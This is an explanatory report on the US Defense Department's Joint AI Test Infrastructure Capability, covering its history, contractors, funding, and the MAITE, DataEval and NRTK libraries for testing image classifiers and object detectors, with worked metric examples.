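# The Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC)

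## The official record: origins, contractors and budget

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a US Department of Defense program that pays companies and laboratories to write software for testing AI models. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI, runs the program. JATIC's main product is a set of Python libraries, many of them open source. Testers use these libraries to measure how well a model classifies images or finds objects in them, and how much its performance drops when image quality declines or an adversary tampers with the images.

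On 13 November 2026 the Department of Defense renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the department since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* explains.) The change follows a September 2026 executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said that existing programs would continue "uninterrupted". It is less clear who is responsible for JATIC within the office. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation*, the manual for a tool that began as the integration point for JATIC software, names the Assessment & Assurance Division as the program's manager. A February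 2025 organization chart (CDAO, 2025) places assurance under a deputy for acquisition and assurance. But Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website lists only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes.

### Testing a model and testing a system

Test and evaluation measures whether a system does what it must, before and after the military fields it. AI assurance is broader and covers all the arguments and evidence, including test results, that give people justified confidence in an AI system. Jon Elliott, then the CDAO's chief of test and evaluation, summarized it as "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence" in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022). He divided the office's assurance work into testing and "responsible AI", the department's term for building and using AI in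 line with its ethical principles.

JATIC's tools deal with two tasks in computer vision. In image classification, a model gives a whole picture one label, such as "truck". In object detection, the model must find each object in the picture and return a box, a label and a confidence score for it. Classification is easy to mark because the label is either right or wrong. For detection, a tester also has to decide when the model's box counts as a match for the box that a human annotator drew. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A tester might accept a match at 0.5 or above.

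MetroStar's *Integrating AI Into Government Agencies*, a contractor's account of its JATIC work, lists precision, recall, F1 score, mean average precision and calibration among the program's focus areas. Suppose an aerial photograph contains ten vehicles, and a detector draws eight boxes, six of which match a real vehicle. The detector's precision, the share of its boxes that are right, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of real vehicles it found, is 6/10, or 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. Accepting boxes with lower confidence scores usually raises recall and lowers precision, so testers also report mean average precision, which averages precision over many levels of recall and then over the object classes. Calibration concerns whether a model that reports 80 percent confidence is right about 80 percent of the time.

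Scores like these describe the trained model by itself. In use, the model runs inside a larger system, with a particular sensor and computer, and an operator acts on its output during a mission. In the CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a briefing from February 2024, the office therefore separates four kinds of testing:

- Model testing measures the model and its data, within limits that the system and the mission set.
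- Systems-integration testing covers the model's reliability, functionality, interoperability, compatibility and security inside a system.
- Human-systems-integration testing covers whether the system helps people understand their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions.
- Operational testing puts the AI-enabled capability through representative missions in a realistic environment, against realistic adversaries.

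JATIC covers only model testing. A detector that does well on stored photographs can still fail in the field, for instance because a radio link degrades the video before the model receives it. Operators can also misuse a good detector. Elliott's list of human factors to test includes trusting a system too much, trusting it too little, and losing attention when there is too little to do.

### From the Joint AI Center to JATIC

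Before the CDAO existed, the Pentagon's AI hub was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). On 11 February 2021 the center asked companies for offers to test AI for the department and "the entire U.S. government", according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence*. It planned to award several blanket purchase agreements, which fix terms in advance so offices can order quickly. The ceiling, the most the government may order under such agreements, was more than $249 million. That figure shows the planned scale, not actual spending.

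Jane Pinelis, the center's testing chief, presented the agreements as a way past the "valley of death", where promising technology fails to reach the people meant to use it. She said vendors needed funding and a contract vehicle to connect them to the military, and the center was trying to supply that connection. By then the JAIC had shifted from building AI products to preparing the rest of the department to adopt them. Its acting deputy director, Jacqueline Tame, said the services and other components had been developing capabilities independently, which hindered the use of AI at scale. The case for JATIC later relied on much the same argument.

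The center had also arranged a way to buy prototypes. In January 2021, the JAIC and the Army Contracting Command at Rock Island engaged the Indiana Innovation Institute to set up and manage "Tradewind", an online environment for buying AI quickly (JAIC, 2021). The CDAO later used Tradewind for JATIC.

The department created the CDAO in February 2022. It merged the JAIC with the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer and the Advana data platform, according to the CDAO's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*. Once the new office reached full operational capability, the JAIC no longer operated as an independent body, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon's New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability*.

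Elliott gave his briefing that August, when JATIC was still largely a plan. He wanted an interoperable set of state-of-the-art software for testing models and algorithms, which would work across many model architectures, deployment environments and military tasks. He argued that the department should produce its own solutions because military tasks are dynamic and poorly constrained, and failures are catastrophic. Testers can also try only a fraction of the conditions a system will meet, and they have trouble generalizing from those. He expected testing to scale up to the whole department in about two years, or around 2024.

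The same briefing has a slide of JATIC "resources" that includes test harnesses, test data, autonomy testing and a "T&E BPA", very probably the blanket purchase agreement from 2021. In mid-2022, then, JATIC was a heading for buying arrangements and data as well as for code. Another entry on the slide was the "T&E Factory", a collection of tools for testing algorithms. Elliott described four that already existed:

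- Armory measures how well a model withstands adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered on purpose so that the model gets them wrong. It came out of a program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), whose collaborators included Two Six, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research.
- XAITK, the Explainable AI Toolkit, also came out of DARPA research. It produces saliency maps, pictures that mark which parts of an image most affected a model's output.
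- Themis is a test harness, meaning software that feeds test data to a model and scores the output. MORSE Corp developed it for the CDAO's testers. It treats each vendor's model as a closed box behind a standard interface, so that testers can run models from different companies in the same way.
- VORTEX evaluates models on streaming video. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed it, and several of the department's video programs had already used it for testing.

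### Why the CDAO started with models and images

The CDAO surveyed defense programs about their testing needs and reported "widespread interest" in infrastructure that the whole department could share. The office wrote that programs were already spending their own money on testing, but that there was "a consistent desire" for central support. The survey is modest evidence of demand, because the briefing omits the questions and the number of programs surveyed, and because the CDAO itself would run the resulting program.

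MetroStar's description of the early program is much less encouraging: "There were no users or demand for JATIC products". Many of the products were hard to obtain or did not work together. MetroStar had some incentive to describe a bleak starting point, since it goes on to describe growing demand during its own work. Still, the two accounts are compatible, because a program manager can want someone else to pay for testing infrastructure without wanting to adopt an unfamiliar Python library.

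In the 2024 briefing, the CDAO named three problems it wanted to solve. The department's AI testers lacked maturity and domain knowledge. Tools were difficult to scale across the department's many environments, platforms and missions. Too few tools covered operationally realistic conditions, such as the weather and sensor faults that affect a camera in service. For testers without AI expertise, the office aimed for methods that would take them 80 to 90 percent of the way to a solution.

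The office said it restricted JATIC to model testing because the same tools can serve many missions and systems, while later stages of testing require knowledge of the particular domain. A library that measures a detector's recall can be used on ships and aircraft, but an operational test of a ship's defenses is of little use elsewhere. The weakness of this choice is that the most reusable tests are also the furthest from the mission, and lack of realism was the third problem on the office's list.

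The briefing contains no comparable reason for starting with images. Existing work probably influenced the choice a good deal, since Themis and VORTEX had both served video programs and XAITK already worked on images.

The CDAO had two kinds of user in mind. *JATIC Capability Demonstration* (Payne, 2025) contains a 16-minute video that the office made in April 2024. In it, a junior test engineer and an advanced AI developer each use JATIC tools on VisDrone, a public set of drone images. The libraries suit organizations that already have a commercial platform for managing models. For those without one, the CDAO offered RAVEN, a bundle of open-source programs for storing models, running tests and displaying results.

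### How the CDAO bought the software

On 21 November 2022 the CDAO issued a call to industry, which Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge* (2022) reproduces in part. Companies had until 3 January 2023 to respond. The CDAO planned to select vendors to develop prototypes during fiscal 2023, which ended in September 2023. It then planned to have the successful prototypes "matured and productionized", meaning turned from research code into software that other offices can install and rely on.

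The call was far narrower than Elliott's briefing three months earlier. It covered image classification and object detection. It excluded language models, autonomous agents, all testing beyond the model itself, simulation environments, and the monitoring of models on devices in the field. The CDAO left those subjects to other programs or to later years of JATIC. Bennet (2022) misread the list of exclusions and reported that the program's goal included natural language processing and performance monitoring.

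Kitware's JATIC award was very likely an Other Transaction, a binding agreement outside most of the regulations that govern ordinary federal contracts. The best evidence is the award's link to Tradewind. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, a page on the company's part in the program, acknowledges government sponsorship under a "Tradewind Project Agreement". The JAIC had set up Tradewind through an Other Transaction agreement, and the CDAO's *Working with Small Businesses* describes the portal as a place where government buyers can solicit for Other Transaction requirements, evaluate proposals and make awards. Congress allows the department to use Other Transactions for prototypes, and a successful prototype can lead to a follow-on production award without a new competition if the first award was competitive. Other developers' awards may have taken a different form.

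The parties to an Other Transaction can negotiate rights in software and data, so the government's rights in unreleased code depend on the terms of each agreement. Kitware states on its page that the government may reproduce and distribute reprints "for Governmental purposes", but this applies to published material, not software. Kitware has made its JATIC toolkits open source, so the government can use and modify them on the same terms as anyone else. MetroStar describes Onyx, the data platform it brought to the program, as built entirely on free and open-source technology, with users keeping full rights to their data. In 2024 the CDAO gave government staff and employees of federally funded research centers access to its current tools through a restricted code repository.

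Kitware completed Phase I and then won a one-year, $2.2 million award for Phase II, which it announced on 7 November 2024 (Kitware, 2024). The money was for maintaining and extending its two toolkits, combining them (for example, using saliency maps to help explain why a model fails on degraded images), and moving them into more operational settings. MetroStar planned to use its own second phase to get the test platform accredited at Impact Level 5, a security level for sensitive but unclassified defense data.

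### The contractors and their products

The 2024 briefing lists eleven tools from seven developers. MetroStar is not on that list, and its row below is based on the company's own account.

| Developer | Product | Purpose | Already open source, according to the CDAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Library of attacks on models and defenses against them | Yes |
| Two Six | Armory | Testbed for running and scoring attacks at scale | Yes |
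| ARiA | Dataset analysis library | Measures of similarity, drift and complexity in datasets | No |
| Kitware | XAITK | Saliency maps | Yes |
| Kitware | Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) | Realistic image degradation based on sensor models | No |
| MIT | jatic toolbox | Common data types and protocols that let the tools work together | No |
| MIT | rAI Toolbox | Altered images for testing robustness | Yes |
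| Quansight | Nebari | Data science platform | Yes |
| MORSE | Terminus | Splits data into training, validation and test sets without bias across subclasses | No |
| MORSE | RealLabel | Finds probable labeling errors in a dataset | No |
| MORSE | Gradient | Builds test reports as PowerPoint files | No |
| MetroStar | Test platform, drawing on Onyx | Stores models and data, runs tests and displays results | Not listed |

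Five of the eleven listed tools already existed as open-source software. That fits the CDAO's stated purpose of moving existing work into the department by making it more mature and easier to use. A tool's place on the list is therefore weak evidence of a JATIC contract. IBM's toolbox, for instance, also existed outside the program, and the list doesn't show who paid for which piece of work. The briefing does not name RAVEN's developer, but MetroStar probably helped build it, because RAVEN's functions match MetroStar's description of the test platform almost item by item, including the management of multiple graphics processors.

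The set of tools changed between 2022 and 2024. Armory and XAITK carried over from the T&E Factory, but Themis and VORTEX are not on the 2024 list. MORSE is listed again, now with three smaller products, while the Applied Physics Laboratory no longer appears.

Signs of change after 2024 come from outside the CDAO. OpenTeams, which was not among the developers in 2024, now hosts the documentation for Checkmaite. Checkmaite gives analysts who do not know the individual JATIC tools one interface for evaluating models and analyzing datasets. Greystones Group won a CDAO task order for AI talent in September 2024, and Intelligence Community News filed the story under JATIC, but that label does not establish what, if anything, the company does for the program. No source confirms that any of the developers in the table has left.

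### What is known of the money

OpenTeams says JATIC is funded for fiscal years 2023 to 2029 (October 2022 through September 2029). Funding for the later years can only be planned, because Congress appropriates the money year by year.

No public total for the program is known. The $2.2 million for Kitware's second phase is the only firm figure for a JATIC award, and it covers one company for one year. Multiplying it by the number of developers would be guesswork because much of the software already existed and the products vary widely in size.

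Budget summaries give much larger totals, but none of them is JATIC's budget. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* lists a fiscal 2025 request of $371.8 million for the CDAO's development program element, a budget unit that groups related projects. The same unit had $274.9 million in fiscal 2023 and $615.2 million in fiscal 2024. It includes the AI/ML Scaffolding project, which supports testing frameworks among other things, but it also funds the Advana data platform, workforce training and the Defense Digital Service.

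For fiscal 2026, the department requested $582.6 million under another program element, summarized in HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*. Planned activities include testing and evaluation tools, data labeling, generative AI pilots and cloud services for military commands. The summary does not mention JATIC. The increase from $53.3 million the year before reflects a broad realignment of AI projects, so it is not evidence of growth in testing.

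The trade press connects JATIC to the budget but gives no figure for it. Martin (2025), in *Breaking Down the DOD's Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25*, listed the program's planned work: testing tools for the whole department, further research on adversarial attacks, "model cards" that record what a model is and what data went into it, and data repositories for defense uses. Martin wrongly expanded the acronym as "Joint Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Center". JATIC is a software program, and the CDAO's own briefings call it the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. Martin's total for the CDAO in fiscal 2025, $139.9 million, is well below the $371.8 million in HigherGov's summary, and the article does not explain what the smaller sum covers. The authoritative budget source would be the research budget books of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which break program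 elements down into projects and planned work. They would show whether JATIC has its own line in any year up to fiscal 2027.

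## The published code: common interfaces and dataset checks

The JATIC contractors built their tools separately, and tools from different developers rarely work together without extra code. One detector might return its boxes as a PyTorch tensor (an array in the format of a popular machine-learning library), while a test tool accepts only a plain list. Developers usually fix this with an adapter, a short piece of code that converts one format into the other. A team with 6 models and 5 test tools could need as many as 30 adapters, one for every pair. With a shared interface, each model and tool needs at most one adapter, so 11 are enough.

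MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering) is the interface that JATIC's tools share. MAITE's developers warn that improvised adapters can be slow to write, fragile and badly documented. They hope a growing supply of compatible tools will attract users, who will then add more tools. MAITE will save less work if it changes, because developers may then have to revise all 11 adapters.

### From the jatic toolbox to MAITE

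The "jatic toolbox" on the CDAO's February 2024 list is MAITE under its old name. According to MAITE's *Changelog* (2025), the developers first released the package on 12 May 2023 and renamed it on 20 December 2023. The renamed version also incorporated a system from Quansight for registering models and datasets. A day later, the developers put the package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which anyone can install it.

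In March 2024 the developers redesigned the interface protocols in response to users' experience, breaking compatibility with existing code. They also temporarily withdrew the functions for loading models and datasets from outside libraries. In June 2024 they removed the dependency on PyTorch, and in spring 2025 they added ready-made wrappers for some popular outside software, including the YOLO family of object detectors.

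MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center, maintains MAITE with money from the CDAO and the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The release on MAITE's package page is 0.10.5, from 19 November 2026. By convention, a version number below 1.0 means the interface may still change.

### Five protocols and one evaluation

A protocol in Python is a written list of the methods and data types an object must offer so that other code can use it. MIT's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025) sets out five of them:

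- A dataset returns a single item when given its position, and reports how many items it holds.
- A data loader supplies the items in batches.
- A model takes a batch of images and returns a batch of predictions.
- An augmentation takes a batch and returns an altered version, for instance with added noise. It can also record what it did, such as the exact angle of a rotation.
- A metric compares predictions with the correct answers and calculates a score.

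Each protocol has one version for image classification and another for object detection. An item in an object-detection dataset consists of an image, a target and metadata. The image is a three-dimensional array ordered by color channel, height and width. The target holds a box, a label and a score for every object in the image. Each box is four numbers, the horizontal and vertical positions of one corner followed by those of the opposite corner. The only required metadata is an identifier, but a tester can add fields such as the hour of the day.

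A prediction has the same form as a target, except that its boxes, labels and confidence scores come from the model. Since April 2025, a model can also return a score for every possible class for each box, so a tester can see whether a detector that labeled an object "truck" scored "bus" almost as high.

A tester who wants to score an existing detector would go through these steps:

1. The tester writes a wrapper around the detector. The wrapper takes a batch of images, converts them to the detector's own format, runs the detector and repackages its output as MAITE predictions.
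2. The tester wraps the dataset in a similar way and chooses a metric.
3. The tester passes all of them to MAITE's `evaluate` function, which fetches the data in batches and applies an augmentation if the tester has supplied one.
4. The model makes its predictions for each batch, and the metric stores what it needs from the predictions and the correct answers.
5. After the last batch, the metric calculates the score.

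MIT gives an example of the scoring with three boxes in one image. The metric is intersection over union (IoU).

| Annotator's box | Model's box | Shared area | Total area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 10, 10) | (1, 1, 12, 12) | 81 | 121 | 0.67 |
| (100, 100, 120, 120) | (100, 100, 120, 120) | 400 | 400 | 1.00 |
| (200, 200, 300, 300) | (180, 180, 270, 270) | 4,900 | 13,200 | 0.37 |

The mean is 0.68. With a threshold of 0.5, a tester would count two hits and one miss. MIT's sample code is too simple for real use because it pairs the boxes by their position in the list. Real detectors return boxes in any order, and often too many or too few, so a practical metric must first match the boxes that belong together.

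MAITE can also score saved predictions. A company that will not hand over its model could therefore run the model itself and send the predictions, but the tester would have to trust that they came from that model.

### What a type check misses

An object complies with a Python protocol if it has the right methods with the right types, whatever class it descends from. Many software frameworks instead require a developer to declare a class as a descendant of one of the framework's own, which makes the code depend on the framework. With protocols, a company can write a compliant model without installing MAITE, and two JATIC tools can work together without depending on each other. MAITE's developers point out that its core needs only two other packages. This is useful on restricted military networks, where each new package may need approval.

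Developers can verify compliance by running a static type checker, which reads code without executing it and reports mismatches. It would catch a detector that returns a bare array where a metric needs boxes, labels and scores. Python does not enforce these types when the code runs, so developers have to run the checker themselves.

The type checker checks the types of values but not their meanings. Suppose a dataset numbers its classes 0 for "car" and 1 for "truck", and a model does the reverse. Both use numbers as labels, so the code passes the check, but a model that classified every image correctly would be scored as wrong every time. Box formats can cause the same problem. Some detectors describe a box by one corner, its width and its height. For the annotator's box (100, 100, 120, 120), such a detector would correctly return (100, 100, 20, 20). MAITE would treat this as a box with its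 left edge at 100 and its right edge at 20, and would calculate an overlap of zero.

A score of zero looks suspicious, but if a model swaps two rare classes out of twenty, its score drops only slightly and the tester may well blame the model. Confidence scores carry a similar risk, because MAITE allows either probabilities or raw outputs that do not lie between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.5 means something different for each, and a calibration measure needs probabilities.

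JATIC's own documentation contains an inconsistency of this kind. MIT specifies images in the order channel, height, width. The package page for DataEval, a JATIC library that checks datasets, requires images in a MAITE dataset to be in the order height, width, channel, and includes instructions for rearranging them. A type checker accepts both orders. Many models would crash on the wrong order, which is the better outcome. But the sample classifier in MIT's documentation flattens each image into one long row of numbers, so it would accept a rearranged image of the right size and return a meaningless prediction. The simplest safeguard is for testers to draw a few predictions on their images before trusting any score.

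The protocols have two further limits. A MAITE model only has to provide predictions and an identifier, so tests that need its inner workings, such as gradient-based attacks, require access beyond the protocol. The protocols also set no standard for building a chain of tests or keeping a central record of it, although MAITE's developers want them to make that possible. Two teams can therefore use the same components and still struggle to reproduce each other's results.

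### DataEval: checking the data

DataEval, which the company ARiA develops under a CDAO contract, checks images and labels for problems that a correct interface doesn't fix. It works on MAITE datasets, and many of its functions also accept plain arrays.

If the same picture is in both the training set and the test set, a model can score well by memorizing it. DataEval can look for such duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from the images. It can also look for near-duplicates with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image, ideally so that similar images have similar lists. In ARiA's example, DataEval searches CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs, and finds three pairs of near-duplicates. The example uses raw pixels as the embedding, but ARiA recommends a pre-trained model for real work.

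Outliers are images, labels or bounding boxes with unusual statistics. OpenTeams' *dataeval Cleaning Tutorial* describes a procedure for object detection that flags label categories with unusual statistics for a person to investigate, and removes outlier boxes. Removing boxes from a test set is risky because a tiny box could be an annotator's mistake or a distant vehicle the detector should find, and deleting hard cases makes a model look better than it is.

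#### Balance and coverage

A dataset can have equal numbers of every class and still be biased. Suppose it has 50 trucks and 50 buses, but the photographers took most of the trucks by day and most of the buses at night. A model could then learn to tell day from night instead of trucks from buses. DataEval has an evaluator called Balance for its bias checks, and a standard measure of this kind of link is mutual information:

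I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) )

Here X is the class, Y is the time of day, and p(x, y) is the share of images with that combination. The sum runs over all combinations. If 25 images fall into each of the four combinations, the mutual information is 0, so knowing the time of day doesn't help predict the class. If all the trucks are in daylight and all the buses in darkness, it is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common classes. With 40 trucks by day, 10 trucks at night, 10 buses by day and 40 buses at night, it is about 0.28 bits. DataEval may scale its result differently. The measure can detect a link to the time of day only if the metadata includes the time.

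Coverage concerns conditions that are rare in a dataset or missing from it. An image with few close neighbors among the embeddings may show a situation the dataset barely covers, such as snow. This method can only find sparse areas among existing images, so if a dataset contains no snow at all, someone who knows the mission has to notice that it is missing.

#### Drift

Drift is a change over time between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. DataEval includes several drift detectors, and also a function for measuring divergence between two sets of images with a minimum spanning tree. The tree connects all the images from both sets, by their embeddings, with the shortest possible total length of links and no loops. The standard formula is:

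D = 1 − R × (m + n) / (2 × m × n)

The two sets contain m and n images, and R is the number of links between images in different sets. D is near 0 when the sets are alike, because their images mix and many links cross between the sets, and near 1 when the sets are very different and few links cross.

Suppose brightness is the only feature. Three training images have brightness 1, 2 and 3, and three images from the field have 7, 8 and 9. The tree has five links, and only the one from 3 to 7 crosses between the sets. D is therefore 1 − 1 × 6/18, or about 0.67. If the training images were at 1, 3 and 5 and the field images at 2, 4 and 6, all five links would cross. The formula would give −0.67, which testers treat as 0. Small samples limit how high D can go, because at least one link must always cross. With three images in each set, D cannot exceed 0.67, but with 100 in each it can reach 0.99.

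High divergence gives testers a reason to label some new data and measure performance again, though it does not prove that the model has become worse. A detector may work just as well on brighter images, for example. The CDAO's 2022 call excluded monitoring models on fielded devices, but ARiA now also offers DataEval for monitoring data after deployment.

#### The best achievable performance

Sometimes a model scores badly because the task is impossible with the data available. If trucks and buses look identical in blurry images, no model can separate them reliably. DataEval has a function that uses nearest neighbors to estimate the Bayes error rate, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve.

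The method gives each image the label of its closest neighbor and counts the mistakes. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with two classes and unlimited data, the Bayes error rate lies between (1 − √(1 − 2e)) / 2 and e, where e is the method's error rate. If e is 18 percent, the lower bound is (1 − √0.64) / 2, or 10 percent. The best possible accuracy would then be between 82 and 90 percent, so a program that required 95 percent would need better images rather than a better model. With real datasets the bounds are only estimates. They also apply to the embedded images, so a poor embedding can make an easy task look very hard.

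ARiA's *Explanations* (2024) lists two related tools. One estimates an upper limit on average precision, and the other, called sufficiency, concerns whether a dataset is large enough for a given model. Both could help a program office decide whether to pay for more labeled data.

### MORSE's three tools

MORSE's products cover work before and after the model test. Terminus, the data splitter, addresses a weakness of random splits. If 10 of 100 images show night scenes and a tester picks 20 at random, the test set has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of containing no night scenes. A tool can prevent this by splitting the day and night images separately.

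RealLabel finds probable labeling errors. A common method is to look for places where a model's confident predictions differ from the annotators' labels, such as a truck detected with 98 percent confidence where nobody drew a box. A person should review these cases, and preferably a model other than the one under test should be used to find them. If testers correct only the labels that differ from the tested model's predictions, they will fix the errors that lower its score and leave those that raise it.

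Gradient turns results into PowerPoint reports. DataEval now has its own function for label errors, and ARiA's *Explanations* (2026) includes a page on data leakage, so ARiA's library overlaps with part of MORSE's work. None of MORSE's three tools has a known public release.

### Putting the parts together: checkmaite and RAVEN

Each library still requires some programming. Checkmaite has a graphical interface that spares analysts most of this work, and programmers can call the same functions from code. It builds on the MAITE protocols, according to OpenTeams' *checkmaite*, so an analyst can supply one wrapped model and one wrapped dataset for every compatible tool to use.

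In a typical sequence, the analyst could clean the dataset with DataEval, score the detector on the original images, and then score it again on degraded ones. The analyst can use the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) for the last step because its developers have wrapped its image perturbations as MAITE augmentations, according to NRTK's *MAITE Interoperability*. Checkmaite can also load standard models from the public library torchvision, run a model on a remote machine, and save results for later queries, according to OpenTeams. PyPI now lists two companion packages under the same account, datamaite for loading and converting datasets and modelmaite for ready-made model wrappers.

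RAVEN, the CDAO's bundle for organizations without a commercial platform, handles tasks that support testing, such as storing models and data. Nebari, Quansight's open-source platform, gives data science teams a shared place to work and run code. OpenTeams mentions neither in its introduction to checkmaite. RAVEN has no known public release, and it is unclear whether anyone still develops it.

### Releases and maintenance in late 2026

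| Package | Latest confirmed release | Date | License | Maintained in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAITE | 0.10.5 | 19 November 2026 | MIT | Yes |
| DataEval | 1.2.1 | 10 November 2026 | MIT | Yes |
| NRTK | 1.1.0 | Probably after February 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Probably |
| checkmaite | 0.2.0 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Probably |
| XAITK | 0.14.2 | Not confirmed | Apache 2.0 | Unclear |
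| HEART | 0.7.0 | 8 July 2025 | MIT | Unclear |
| Nebari | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Open source | Unclear |
| Terminus, RealLabel, Gradient | None known | – | – | Unclear |
| RAVEN | None known | – | – | Unclear |

The evidence is strongest for MAITE and DataEval, which both had new releases in November 2026. The information about DataEval's license comes from *aria-ml/dataeval* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. ARiA also publishes a package of ready-made MAITE datasets, last updated on 9 March 2026 according to PyPI's *recent updates for maite-datasets* (2026).

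Kitware had released the first stable version of NRTK, 1.0.0, by 26 February 2026, the date on Anaconda's *nrtk* package. Version 1.1.0 very likely came later. NRTK's package page lists two current maintainers. According to that page, version 1.0.4 met the requirements of "JATIC Maturity Level I", which suggests that the program assesses individual releases and not just the contractors' overall work.

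XAITK, Kitware's saliency toolkit, is harder to judge. Kitware's *Release Notes* (2023) go up to version 0.14.1, while *xaitk-saliency* on DepScope, a third-party index, lists 0.14.2. A separate package, xaitk-jatic, connects the toolkit to MAITE, and xaitk-jatic's *0.8.1* records an update for MAITE 0.9.2. piwheels' *maite* dates MAITE 0.9.1 to 18 December 2025, so Kitware was probably still working on the package in 2026. MAITE has since reached 0.10.5, and the package may need another update.

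HEART extends IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for defense testers and follows the MAITE protocols. Piwheels' *heart-library* lists twelve releases between April 2024 and July 2025. The list dates from July 2025, so it doesn't show whether development continued after that. The license in the table comes from *heart-library*, a third-party entry for the older version 0.3.3.

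## Experiments: how the model tests work and what they have shown

NRTK, XAITK and HEART test a model by changing its input images and measuring how the output changes. NRTK imitates bad weather and imperfect cameras. XAITK covers parts of an image to find out which parts the model relies on. HEART searches for small changes that make the model fail. Researchers have published many experiments on these general methods, but very few on the JATIC tools.

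### NRTK: imperfect cameras and bad weather

NRTK grew out of Kitware's research with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency on how human and machine vision correlate. Imaging specialists have traditionally rated image quality by what a person can make out. *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) made an early comparison on overhead images and concluded that human and machine interpretability "differ significantly". A tester therefore can't assume that a detector will work on every image an analyst can read.

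#### The sensor model

NRTK's most detailed tools use pyBSM, an open-source sensor model that Daniel LeMaster and Michael Eismann introduced in 2017. The tester supplies a clean reference image and describes a camera and a scene. The simulation, which pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts* explains, then goes roughly like this:

1. The software calculates the blur from each cause, including turbulence in the air, diffraction in the lens, poor focus and vibration (jitter).
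2. It combines these into a single blur and applies it to the image.
3. It resamples the image to the pixel spacing that the simulated camera would record from the chosen distance.
4. It adds electronic noise and rounds each brightness value to a level the camera can store.

Each cause of blur has a transfer function, which gives the share of contrast that survives at each level of detail. The shares multiply, so if the lens preserves 60 percent of the contrast in fine detail and vibration preserves 50 percent of that, the image keeps 30 percent. These blurs can only degrade an image, so the reference image has to be better than anything the simulated camera could produce.

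The example settings in NRTK's *Sensor Noise and Resolution Effects Simulation Module* show the effect of distance. The camera is 9,000 meters up and 60,000 meters away along the ground, so the straight-line distance is about 60,700 meters. Its pixels are 8 millionths of a meter apart and its focal length is 4 meters. Each pixel covers:

pixel spacing × distance / focal length = 0.000008 × 60,700 / 4 ≈ 0.12 meters

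Each pixel in the reference image covers 0.02 meters, so a five-meter truck seen from the side is 250 pixels long. It would shrink to about 41 pixels, each covering about 0.12 meters. Jitter of two millionths of a radian would also move the line of sight by 0.12 meters, or one of these larger pixels.

A physical model is realistic only if its settings are. The same documentation gives 500,000 electrons as an example of "light" read noise, the noise from reading out the pixels. That is five times the default maximum charge a pixel can hold, and the code example a few lines earlier uses 25 electrons. Testers should take their values from the data sheet of the camera they plan to use.

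#### A haze test, step by step

For haze, pyBSM takes a code for visibility, such as 23 or 5 kilometers. NRTK also has a simpler haze tool, which approximates the scattering of light without the full physics, according to NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module*. Its settings fit the standard formula:

new brightness = t × old brightness + (1 − t) × sky brightness, where t = e^(−factor × depth)

With the depth set to 1 everywhere, a haze factor of 1 leaves 37 percent of the contrast. A car that was 80 brightness levels darker than the road would be 29 levels darker at a factor of 1 and 7 levels darker at a factor of 2.5.

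In a Kitware demonstration, *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis ran a small YOLOv11 detector on one drone photograph. It found 15 cars, 5 people, 2 trucks and a motorcycle in the clean image. They then applied 30 levels of haze and plotted mean average precision against the haze factor. The score fell almost in a straight line from 1.0 to zero at a factor of about 2.5. Small objects disappeared sooner than medium-sized ones. A tester can use such a curve to find the severity at which the score falls to the lowest acceptable level. If the line were exactly straight, for example, a score of 0.6 would correspond to a factor of 1.0.

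The presenters advise using more images in real tests, but the small sample isn't the only weakness. They scored the detector against its own detections on the clean image, not against human labels, so the curve measures the detector's stability rather than its accuracy. The score would have started at 1.0 even if the detector had missed ten people in the clean image. The score also gives each class equal weight, so the one motorcycle counts as much as all 15 cars, and losing it lowers the score by 0.25.

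The presenters also misread part of their result. They say objects near the bottom of the frame were still detected because a depth map put the thickest haze at the horizon. However, their code for the haze test doesn't pass NRTK a depth map, so it applied the same haze everywhere. NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations*, a longer version of the test, has the same mismatch between explanation and code. A more likely explanation is that nearby objects look bigger. The experiment measured sensitivity to lost contrast, which is only part of what fog does to an image.

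A limit such as "factor 1.5" is also hard to apply in the field, because crews know the visibility but not the haze factor. Under the standard formula, a factor of 1.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 2.6 times the distance to the target, if visibility means the distance at which 2 percent of contrast remains.

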